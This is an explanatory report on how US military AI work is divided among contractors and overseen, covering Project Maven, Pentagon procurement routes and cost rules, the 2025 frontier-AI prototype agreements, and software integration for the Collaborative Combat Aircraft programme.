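# How military AI development is divided among defence contractors and overseen

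## Who builds military AI, and the terms needed to follow the work

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in drone video, sorting intelligence reports, proposing targets or steering an unmanned aircraft. Governments pay for it and decide what it must do, but companies write most of it. A single system may combine work from a weapons maker, a software firm, a cloud host, an AI laboratory and several smaller suppliers, some of which have no contract with the government. How a government divides this work affects who knows about a project, whether its parts fit together, how many places a spy can attack, and whom a legislature can question when something goes wrong.

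Outsiders know most about the American case. The US Department of Defense (DoD), or Pentagon, publishes contract notices, strategy memos and reports by its inspector general, and leaks have filled some of the gaps. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

### The layers of a system

A military AI system can be divided into five layers, and a different company can supply each. The lowest layer is computing, which consists of processors, data centres and the cloud services through which customers rent them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell cloud services, and Nvidia designs many of the processors. The next layer up is data, which includes sensor recordings, reports and the labels that people attach to images so that a program can learn to tell a truck from a tree. The military usually owns the recordings, while specialised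 firms organise the labelling.

The model is the program produced by training on such data. It may do one narrow job, such as detecting vehicles in video, or it may be a **frontier model**, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The application is what a soldier or analyst uses, such as a map, a list of detections or a button for approving a target. The best-known supplier of these applications is Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources. The last layer is the weapon or command system that acts on the result, such as an aircraft, a missile or the network that carries orders. Its suppliers include long-established weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and newer firms such as Anduril, which makes autonomous systems. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of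 Military AI*, Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

The layers overlap. Google rents out computing and also makes models, and an application through which commanders assign targets is already most of a command system. The division is still useful because a buyer may be able to replace one layer and keep the rest. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks that covered several layers. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) lists among the suppliers OpenAI and Google for models, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle for cloud services, and Nvidia. Emil Michael, the under secretary who leads the Pentagon's AI work, explained that it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner.

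### Companies and offices

A **prime contractor** has a contract directly with the government. A **subcontractor** is paid by a prime contractor or another subcontractor and has no contract of its own with the government. These terms describe a firm's legal position, not its size or skill, so one of the largest technology companies in the world can be a subcontractor to a little-known firm. The **integrator** is responsible for making separately built parts work as one system. The integrator is often the prime contractor, but it can also be a government team.

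On the government's side, a **programme office** sets the requirements, manages the contracts and accepts the product. These duties may be split among several organisations. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) describes one such arrangement. A contracting officer at the Army Contracting Command administered the contracts, and an official at the Army Research Laboratory followed the contractors' progress daily. The project's own chief served as technical monitor and checked whether the software did what the contract required. Officials and contractors met every week. The inspectors found that this monitoring complied with the rules, but that the project team had never written down its procedures, so the knowledge could be lost when staff left. They recommended that the team document the procedures, and closed the recommendation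 after it did.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) works across the whole Pentagon. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, quotes the directive that makes its head the principal officer for speeding up the adoption of data, analytics and AI. The armed services also buy AI through many programmes of their own, which each service runs differently. In the Army, AI is usually part of a larger machine, so the office that buys a combat vehicle also manages its targeting aid. The Navy has a government-owned "software factory" for the combat systems of its surface ships. The Air Force has a detailed guidebook for buying AI, but it is not binding and individual offices follow it unevenly. Courtney, a naval officer, objects that these methods do not carry over from one service to another.

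### Project Maven, 2017 to 2025

Project Maven is the longest-running large example of this division of labour. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, created it on 26 April 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the team's first task was to automate part of that work for the campaign against the Islamic State. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), already divided the work into these layers. The team was to organise data labelling, develop or buy algorithms, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. According to the Department of Defense, the immediate aim was to recognise 38 classes of objects. The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the team, which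 also sent Work a monthly progress report.

Google joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor to the prime contractor, ECS Federal, a technology company in Virginia. The evidence is a set of internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that "the contract is not direct with Google but through a partner (ECS)", and that its terms prevented press releases without mutual consent. She put Google's share at $15 million of a deal worth $25 million to $30 million. Later usage was looser. In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept (2019), the Google executive Kent Walker wrote of "our image-recognition contract with the US Department of Defense" and did not mention ECS.

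In October 2017 Google sent raw images for Project Maven to CrowdFlower, later Figure Eight, a company that splits large jobs into tiny tasks for online workers. The Intercept (2019) reported that these workers supplied the first labels used to train Google's software to distinguish buildings, trees and other objects. A Figure Eight account executive said the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, but the report does not show which of them handled Maven's images. AWS ran some of the project's computing workloads, according to the leaked emails.

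The public learned of Google's part on 6 March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it. A Google spokesperson confirmed the work the same day in Vanian's *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (2018). The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) revealed the route through ECS, and the leaked emails confirmed it at the end of May. Black had predicted that the news would leak and had warned that the public could obtain contracting records under the Freedom of Information Act.

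Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned. Google announced on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew the contract (The Intercept, 2018). The contract expired in March 2019, and Google left the model layer but kept a place in the computing layer, at least for a time. Walker explained in his email that another company, which he did not name, would take over and use basic Google cloud computing for some workloads.

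ECS stayed on Maven throughout. The inspector general found that between September 2018 and February 2020, the Pentagon awarded three Maven contracts to ECS, one to MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement to Carnegie Mellon University and a group of academic partners. Most details of what each award covered are blacked out in the published text. ECS advertises that it has been Maven's "Prime Integrator" since the beginning, responsible for fielding hundreds of algorithms. The contract record is consistent with this marketing claim.

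The firms working under ECS are harder to identify. Tech Inquiry, a group that studies procurement records, has matched the code names of ECS's Maven contracts to contract numbers. An entry in LittleSis, a database of ties between companies and officials, associates those contracts with Clarifai, for facial recognition, and with Microsoft, AWS, Palantir and Rebellion Defense. The entry is a second-hand summary and is weaker evidence than the inspector general's list.

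According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, Palantir joined Project Maven shortly after Google withdrew and has been its primary industry partner ever since. Google had been training software to recognise objects, while Palantir is known for Maven Smart System, an application that combines data from many sources on a digital map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and a coalition of technology companies, including Palantir, developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

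In January 2023 part of Project Maven moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes this part as the "GEOINT aspects" of Maven, meaning those that concern imagery and location. The agency's programme, NGA Maven, produces labels, computer-vision models and detections, and feeds them into other systems. NGA bought labelling separately, under a contract named Sequoia with a ceiling of $708 million. Defense Daily reported that NGA Maven became a programme of record, with approved requirements and a settled place in the budget, on 7 November 2023.

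From then on, the name "Maven" covered both NGA's computer-vision programme and Palantir's application. Palantir itself blurred the two in a 2024 press release, quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), writing that Maven had moved to NGA and that it provided the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind the CDAO's joint command-and-control work. In September 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a contract directly with Palantir for a service-wide licence to Maven Smart System, so Palantir was a prime contractor for this purchase.

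| Layer | Google's period, 2017–19 | ECS's later contracts, from 2018 | NGA and Maven Smart System, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | AWS for some workloads; Google | Google for some workloads; AWS and Microsoft, according to LittleSis | Commercial cloud services, with NGA as the authorising agency |
| Data | Military imagery; labels from CrowdFlower's workers | Military imagery | Military imagery; NGA and its labelling contractors |
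| Model | Google | ECS and firms under it; research at Carnegie Mellon | NGA's computer-vision programme |
| Application | Google engineers worked on the user interface | Palantir, from soon after Google's exit | Palantir |
| Weapon or command system | Existing drone and intelligence programmes | Existing drone and intelligence programmes | Service and joint command networks, with Maven Smart System as a command platform |

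The military began using general-purpose models later. By the 2026 war with Iran, it had paired Maven Smart System with Anthropic's model Claude, but a dispute over permitted uses soon unsettled the arrangement.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy whose first principle is speed. He told senior leaders and commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to office software, each under a single accountable leader and with a first demonstration due within six months. He also gave a monthly board the power to waive non-statutory requirements. Every part of the department had 30 days to give the CDAO its current data catalogues. The CDAO could direct the release of any departmental data to cleared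 users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refused its requests had to justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and to require interfaces open enough for another company to connect its parts without the prime contractor's help. The memo sets orders and deadlines but is not evidence that they were met. Three months later, Courtney judged that the orders had not resolved the practical gaps in how the services buy AI.

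### Central control and dispersed work

Hegseth's memo gives the CDAO new powers over data across the department, and it also favours competition among small teams over "centralized planning". These are compatible because control over a project can be concentrated or spread out independently of the work on it. Control means the power to set requirements, open up data, approve software for use and drop a supplier. In 2017, Maven had fairly central control, with one small team reporting monthly to the deputy secretary, while the work passed from ECS to Google to anonymous labellers abroad.

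Maven Smart System in 2025 was closer to the reverse. One company, Palantir, supplied the application, but NGA administered the system, and the Marine Corps arranged its licence together with the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology) and the Army Research Laboratory. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, moved to consolidate some of these responsibilities. His memo, described in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), made Maven Smart System a programme of record. DefenseScoop (2026) adds that he ordered its administration to move from NGA to a CDAO programme office, and its contracts to an existing Army agreement, by the end of September. Palantir remained the software's builder.

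Contracts do not fully show who controls a project. The Pentagon could legally direct ECS but had no contract that let it direct Google. Yet in October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven, visited about 50 members of Google's team, and Google engineers went to Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use their product. Google also influenced the Pentagon. When Google's executives, under pressure from their staff, decided to give up the work in 2018, the Pentagon had to find another supplier for a central part of its project.

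## How the work is bought and divided among companies

The Pentagon buys military AI mainly through ordinary contracts, ordering contracts, small-business awards, enterprise licences and agreements known as "other transactions". The choice of route affects which companies can compete, what officials learn about a supplier's costs and methods, and how easily a trial can grow into a large order. The routes overlap. A small firm may hold an ordering contract, for example, and "enterprise licence" describes what the Pentagon buys more than the legal form it uses.

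### Ordinary contracts and ordering contracts

An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US government purchases. Officials normally publish a requirement and let any qualified firm bid, but they may negotiate with a single firm, in a sole-source award, if they can justify it. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists both kinds. Lockheed Martin received a sole-source contract worth $58.5 million to maintain relay control systems. BAE Systems won a $172.4 million order for systems engineering in a competition that received only one offer. A contract described as competitive was therefore open to rival bids but may have received none.

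The contract's terms determine what officials learn about price. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the company. Under a cost-plus contract, it reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee, so it has to examine those costs. For contracts above a certain value, a company may also have to provide **certified cost or pricing data**. These can include labour costs, invoices for similar sales and catalogue prices, and the company must certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data are defective, the government can reduce the price and charge interest. Officials learn about a supplier's methods only through the reports, tests or access to the work that the contract requires.

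An **ordering contract** sets terms and a spending ceiling, and the government places separate orders under it later. One or more companies may hold it. On that same day in July 2025, two small firms won a shared $9.8 million contract for refinishing services and will compete for each order. Ternion, a small software company in Alabama, received a $17 million ordering contract for Marine Corps simulation software without competition, and the government committed no money at signing. The FAR, including its rules on price, still governs such orders, but officials do not have to hold a new open competition for every purchase. A company outside the contract cannot bid for the orders, though it may work on them as a subcontractor.

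### Small-business awards and enterprise licences

In a small-business award, or set-aside, officials close the competition to larger firms. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, that set-asides made up about 34% of federal AI contracts by number. Only 12 of the 1,743 contracts in their data were set aside for businesses owned by disabled veterans. A set-aside does not in itself exempt a contract from the ordinary price rules, but many small awards fall below the value at which companies must supply certified data.

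Small firms also win work outside set-asides. Danbury Mission Technologies, listed as a small business in the July notices, received a $95 million ordering contract to support a laser detection system, and no other firm could bid for it.

An **enterprise licence** lets a whole organisation use a supplier's product on agreed terms. The largest AI-related example is the Army's 2025 plan to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, cite this agreement as a sign of how quickly AI contracting is growing. Under a shared ordering contract, several holders can keep underbidding one another for years, whereas an Army unit that wants Palantir's software has only one possible maker. The buyer can bargain over volume, but its main leverage is the threat to buy something else, which weakens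 as more units come to depend on the product.

Under a licence, officials can usually compare the price with the supplier's price list, but they learn much less about how the company built the product or what it cost to build. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, negotiates on this basis. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* describes a temporary 71% discount that Google gave government customers on its office software in April 2025. Google, as the seller, sets the price from which that discount is taken. The article also notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its models on the GSA's schedule, a catalogue from which every federal agency may order.

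The rule that most often doesn't apply to military AI purchases is the duty to certify cost data, because the law exempts commercial products. According to Toh and Gledhill, the Pentagon treats both the Army's Maven Smart System licences and the autonomous underwater drones that Anduril sells to the Navy as commercial.

### An other transaction from call to production

An **other transaction** is exempt from the FAR. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials and the company start with a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate terms on matters such as intellectual property and payment. Congress first gave the power to make such agreements to the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, in 1989, and later extended it to the whole department and to prototypes and production. Annual commitments under these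 agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway.

The rules for prototypes are in section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* reproduces as it stood in September 2026. An agreement must meet at least one of four conditions:

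- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

"Nontraditional" is a legal status that large companies can also hold. GAO lists Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, with $1.7 billion in other transactions between 2021 and 2024.

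OpenAI's agreement with the CDAO illustrates the process. The Pentagon began with a "program solicitation", a published call for proposals. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, lists the competition as full and open but doesn't give the number of bidders. It also lists significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, which satisfies the first condition, although it classes OpenAI as a large business. For prototypes expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that an other transaction is essential to the project's success. OpenAI's agreement falls in this range at its full value of $200 million. Officials must notify the defence committees of Congress, at least 30 days in advance, only if the expected cost exceeds $500 million.

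OpenAI began work in June 2025. The original notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, but by March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027. Under Section 4022, the Pentagon may give OpenAI a production award without a new competition if it selected the original participants competitively and OpenAI successfully completes the prototype. The department itself decides whether a prototype has succeeded. The original call need not have mentioned production. For production above $100 million, a senior official must also find that the award is essential to critical national security objectives, and must tell the defence committees when making it. The production award can be an ordinary contract or, like the prototype agreement, an "other transaction".

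A competition for a trial can therefore settle who gets a much larger order. The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers shows the risk. Microsoft developed it and received a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. In 2022, four years after the project's first award, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had never defined the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach, as Toh and Gledhill recount. A congressman reported that it had caused at least one physical impairment in most of the soldiers who tried it. The contract allowed the Army to stop far short of the $21.9 billion ceiling, and after spending about $1.5 billion it cut the programme back and planned a new competition for a redesigned headset.

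The Pentagon makes some "other transaction" agreements with consortia, which are groups of firms, universities and nonprofits interested in one field of technology. A management organisation, usually a nonprofit, recruits the members and sends them the government's calls for proposals. GAO found that consortia accounted for half of the Pentagon's spending commitments on prototype agreements from 2021 to 2024. Federal data often name only the manager. For example, the nonprofit Advanced Technology International is listed as the largest recipient of prototype funding, with $15.5 billion, but it passed most of this on to members of the consortia it runs.

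### The agreements with four AI laboratories

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. The Department of Defense had published OpenAI's award in June. Notices for the other three appeared on the day of the announcement, under the names Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase LLC must be the company through which xAI contracted, since xAI is the only one of the four without a notice in its own name.

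The official notices describe the awards to the four companies as separate prototype other transactions, each with its own number and a fixed amount. Washington Technology instead described them as a shared vehicle under which the companies would compete for task orders, which would make them an ordering contract. The awards' stated purpose is to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both warfighting and office functions. The CDAO particularly wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence.

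The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies may receive test datasets built around military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief officials on how their models perform and what future models may do, and they comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was also to report on how US adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

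Under these terms, the Pentagon may learn a lot about a model's performance but little about what the work costs the supplier. The payment is a fixed amount, and the federal record lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from cost accounting standards, which govern how contractors assign their costs to government work. The exchange also gives suppliers influence over future demand, because they advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and hope to sell it the resulting products.

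The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the laboratories know best what is coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the arrangement was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is strongest where a forecast would affect a purchase, and weaker for early warning about unreleased models, because outsiders cannot assess models they have no access to.

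Later versions of the agreements added products for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the product descriptions. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 allows its engineers to work inside combatant commands and other military formations, to help personnel install and use the system. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over permitted uses while negotiating similar amendments.

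### Ceilings, spending and counts

A **ceiling** is the most the government may spend under an agreement. An **obligation** is money it has legally committed. Press reports often give the ceiling, which can be far larger than the obligation.

| Agreement or group | Announced value or ceiling | Obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Base maintenance in Oklahoma, Alutiiq, July 2025 | $464.1 million | $15,000 at award |
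| CDAO prototype, OpenAI | $200 million | $2.0 million by March 2026 |
| CDAO prototype, Anthropic | $200 million | $2.0 million by August 2025 |
| Cyber Command AI training, OpenAI | $3.5 million | $3.5 million by October 2025 |
| Federal AI contracts counted by Denford and colleagues | $91.8 billion | $7.2 billion |

Each of the four laboratories received an initial commitment of just under $2 million, or 1% of its ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) noted this when OpenAI's award appeared. It also contrasted the agreement's short term with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which can spread their headline value over up to a decade. The term proved longer than the notices suggested. Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists its end date as July 2027.

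At the date of each record, OpenAI's smaller agreement with Cyber Command, recorded in HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, had brought the company a larger commitment than its better-known agreement. Neither record covers all Pentagon spending on these models. The CDAO also gave staff access to commercial models through the Army's language-model workspace, which runs on a product from the company Ask Sage, and through platforms such as Maven Smart System. Payments for this access may go to the platform's supplier first.

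Denford and colleagues offer the broadest recent estimate of the market. They searched federal contracts with effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026 for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 contracts, with $7.2 billion obligated out of a potential $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for almost 99% of the potential value. Most of that value lay in contracts that set a price separately for each order, so a large part of the $91.8 billion is money the government may spend but has not committed.

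A keyword search misses an armoured vehicle with an AI targeting aid if the contract's description mentions only the vehicle. It also misses subcontractors, such as Google when it worked on Maven, and any classified contract left out of the public data. It can also overstate the total, because a broad technology contract that mentions AI as one item among many may be counted at full value. A contract's potential value also depends on the record used. HigherGov lists the maximum for OpenAI's CDAO agreement as $1,999,999, a hundredth of the figure in the official notice.

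The growth figures need similar caution. Denford and colleagues report that potential value rose by 1,912% between their 2024 and 2026 studies. They also count 657 Pentagon contracts in 2024, although their dataset for that year contained only 489 contracts from all agencies. Some of their totals may be cumulative and others not. The upward trend is hardly in doubt, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

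Large established vendors now hold most of the contract value, yet 87% of the firms in the data have only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues see this as a sign of a healthy market that is still developing. It could equally mean that many firms win a trial and nothing afterwards. Finding out which is right would require tracking individual firms from their first award, rather than counting contracts at one date.

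### The dispute over lighter rules

Commercial customers pay for most AI development, so the Pentagon has to attract companies that do not need its business. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a military lawyer, starts from this premise. Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI firms, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their views. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne ranks among the most significant obstacles. The firms preferred quick awards, negotiated terms and room to change the product as they learned what users needed. Such terms suit machine learning because developers often cannot know what a model will do until they have trained and tried it.

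GAO's earlier work supports part of this account. Nontraditional firms told its auditors that they worried about intellectual property, slow awards and having to set up a separate accounting system for government work. These findings explain why firms stay away, but they do not show that the Pentagon gets better software or a fairer price once the rules are gone.

Toh and Gledhill think it often gets neither. Congress first required certified price data in 1962, after repeated revelations of overcharging, and has loosened the requirement since the 1990s. They argue that the data matter most when there is no rival offer to compare, and that companies already track these costs routinely. They also report that the parts maker TransDigm arranged for 95% of its military contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 to fall below the threshold. The inspector general attributed $20.8 million in excess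 profits to the high threshold and other loopholes. In another case, the Air Force paid Boeing more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser.

Congress nevertheless loosened the rules. The defence policy act signed on 18 December 2025 raised the threshold for certified data from $2.5 million to $10 million. Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that the new threshold applies only to contracts made after 30 June 2026. A subcontract signed today may still fall under the $2.5 million threshold if its prime contract is older. Officials must still determine that every price is fair and reasonable, and they may ask for uncertified data to do so. The law firm Taft's *FY26 NDAA* adds that the act raised the approval limit for sole-source awards from $10 million to $100 million.

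For AI, the threshold probably matters less than the exemptions, since Toh and Gledhill expect many AI awards to exceed $10 million. Their more serious complaint is about the legal definition of "commercial", which covers products "of a type" that the public uses, even when a company developed them mainly for the military. They doubt that a version of Maven Smart System adapted for classified information is on sale to the public. The National Law Review reports that the 2025 act also exempted nontraditional contractors from certified price data, federal cost principles and the Pentagon's requirements for business systems. PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules* cites an estimate that this change could affect more than 90% of the defence industrial base.

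In October 2025, when the act was still a set of bills, Toh and Gledhill objected to a Senate proposal to end the 30-day notice to Congress for the largest prototypes. The notice remains in section 4022. They also warned that looser testing rules would leave the Pentagon less able to judge its suppliers' claims.

Their examples of overcharging come from spare parts, engines and other hardware. An official can compare the price of a soap dispenser with one in a shop, but a supplier of AI models spreads its development costs over many customers, and there is no obvious rule for calculating the Army's share. Supporters of the reform reasonably argue that such costs are hard to certify. But without certified costs, officials have little to judge a price by when only a handful of companies make the most advanced models and there is no long history of prices.

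As a compromise, some Pentagon programmes use a flexible agreement for the prototype and an ordinary contract for production. Ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined planned to make this switch, and officials said that ordinary contracts would let them see more of the contractor's costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. The 18 were missile, air-defence and space programmes and were not a representative sample. Software may not divide as neatly into a prototype and a production run. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, but it cannot yet compare the two paths to production. It tracks the production agreements that follow from prototype agreements, but has no systematic record of the prototypes that led to ordinary contracts.

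## How separately built parts are made to work together

When the Pentagon buys the parts of a system from several companies, someone has to connect those parts. An **interface** is the place where two parts meet, together with the rules for what passes between them. Companies that follow the same rules can build their parts separately without knowing much about each other's work. The parts may not fit if the rules are vague, and if one company owns the rules, the Pentagon may have to go back to it for every later change.

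### What the suppliers must agree on

If one company builds an unmanned aircraft and another writes the software that decides its tactics, the programs on board need a common data format so that they all read a given number as the same height in the same units. With machine learning, the format also covers the labels on training data. According to Courtney, when one armed service passes a model to another, the second may be able to use it as it stands. But if the second service wants to retrain the model on its own data, and has labelled those data differently, its engineers must convert them first.

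Timing matters because data go out of date. If an aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, a position report that arrives half a second late is wrong by 125 metres. The suppliers have to agree on how often each part sends data, how late a message may arrive and how to record when a sensor took its reading.

Separately built parts also need a shared set of commands. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave an unmanned jet broad tactical instructions and left its software to work out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. An order to patrol an area works only if the programmers on both sides define it the same way, including where the area ends and when the patrol is over.

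The suppliers must agree in advance how to handle conflicting commands. For example, if an aircraft's tactical software commands a turn that the wings cannot withstand, the flight-control software must be able to reject it. The suppliers must also decide which actions need a person's approval and which message counts as approval.

Each part needs a planned response in case another fails. An aircraft that loses its radio link could circle, fly home or carry on, and the people who design the rest of the system need to know which it will do. The Air Force has brought in Merlin Labs, a company that automates aircraft, to work on detecting faults, recovering from them and adapting to a changed mission, according to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

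### Counting the connections

If engineers connect every part directly to every other, n parts need n(n − 1)/2 connections, so eight parts need 28. If they connect each part to a common standard instead, eight parts need eight connections. Adding a ninth part then takes one more connection, whereas joining it directly to the others could take eight. In a very small system the standard saves nothing, since three parts need three connections either way.

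The formula gives a maximum, because many parts don't need to exchange anything. The Air Force's main programme for unmanned combat aircraft has two aircraft and six suppliers of tactical software, which also makes eight parts. Each supplier's software should run on each aircraft, but it doesn't have to be installed in another supplier's software. Joining the parts directly would therefore take 2 × 6 = 12 interfaces, compared with eight connections to a standard. The saving is much smaller than under the general formula, but it grows with each new aircraft. With five aircraft, the programme would need 30 direct interfaces or 11 connections to the standard.

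A standard has its own drawbacks. Someone has to write it, keep it up to date and check that suppliers follow it. Each supplier has to adapt its product and may have to drop a feature that the standard doesn't support. A mistake in the standard, or a change to it, can affect every part. Testers also still have to check all 12 pairings of aircraft and software, because two products can each follow the standard and still work badly together.

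Taylor's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (2025) reports that the U.S. Air Force is trying to bring its several standards for aircraft electronics and weapons into one "family of architectures". Some of these standards are **reference architectures**, published designs that fix how parts from different suppliers must connect. One, for aircraft mission equipment, has absorbed two older standards, according to ExecutiveGov. In a 2018 presentation, the Air Force said reference architectures gave designers a starting point and made testing easier, but it listed the process for setting requirements as a problem still to solve.

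### Who joins the parts

The government can integrate the parts itself. Its engineers have no product to sell, so they have little reason to favour one supplier, and the government keeps what they learn when a contract ends. But it must employ enough people who understand the software. The Air Force had such people in the F-22 test, including its 309th Software Engineering Group and a branch that works on autonomy software for unmanned aircraft.

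Government integration can also reproduce the divisions between offices. Courtney warns that the Army offices that buy different machines may build AI tools that duplicate each other and do not work together. The Army set up Project Linchpin to give its programmes common tools for developing models, but he says connecting it to the Army's existing networks has been difficult.

The government can instead hire one company to coordinate the others. The Navy did this on a small scale in 2024, when it chose Shield AI to install its Hivemind autonomy software on a high-speed target drone built by Kratos. According to ASDNews' *Shield AI Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future CCA* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement, Shield AI was the "lead systems integrator", managing changes to the drone, the fitting of its payload and coordination between companies and government teams. The drone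 flew a mission beyond its remote operator's visual range. An official quoted by NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, said the team had needed only 16 months.

A lead contractor gives the customer one firm to hold responsible and can settle technical disputes quickly, but its interests can conflict with the customer's. Shield AI coordinated the project and also supplied its central software, so it had little commercial reason to make that software easy to replace. Sixteen months is a good result for one type of drone, but it is weak evidence about a programme with dozens of suppliers, where the lead contractor might help decide how much work its rivals receive.

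The owner of a software platform can also be the integrator, as Palantir is when other companies connect their products to Maven Smart System. The customer gets a working application from the start and does not have to design the interfaces. But Palantir can influence what data rival products may access and what they may do on the platform. A platform owner's influence grows with each product that others connect, whereas a lead contractor's should end with its contract. A customer that leaves the platform may also have to rebuild every connection.

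### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme combines these roles. Its unmanned jets fly alongside crewed fighters and strike targets, scout or jam enemy electronics with little direction from the pilots. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build at least 150 between them by the end of the decade, and it eventually wants about 1,000. The price is classified, but the stated goal is about a third of the cost of an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

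The Air Force buys the tactical software under separate contracts. It admitted six companies to a six-year pool and paid three of them to begin work, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Two of the six also build the aircraft.

| Company | Aircraft in the first production contracts | Autonomy software it has flown | Place in the software pool, June 2026 |
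|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | FQ-44A | Lattice | Funded |
| General Atomics | FQ-42A | – | Not yet funded |
| RTX Collins Aerospace | None | Sidekick | Funded |
| Shield AI | None | Hivemind | Funded |
| Lockheed Martin | None | – | Not yet funded |
| Northrop Grumman | None | Prism | Not yet funded |

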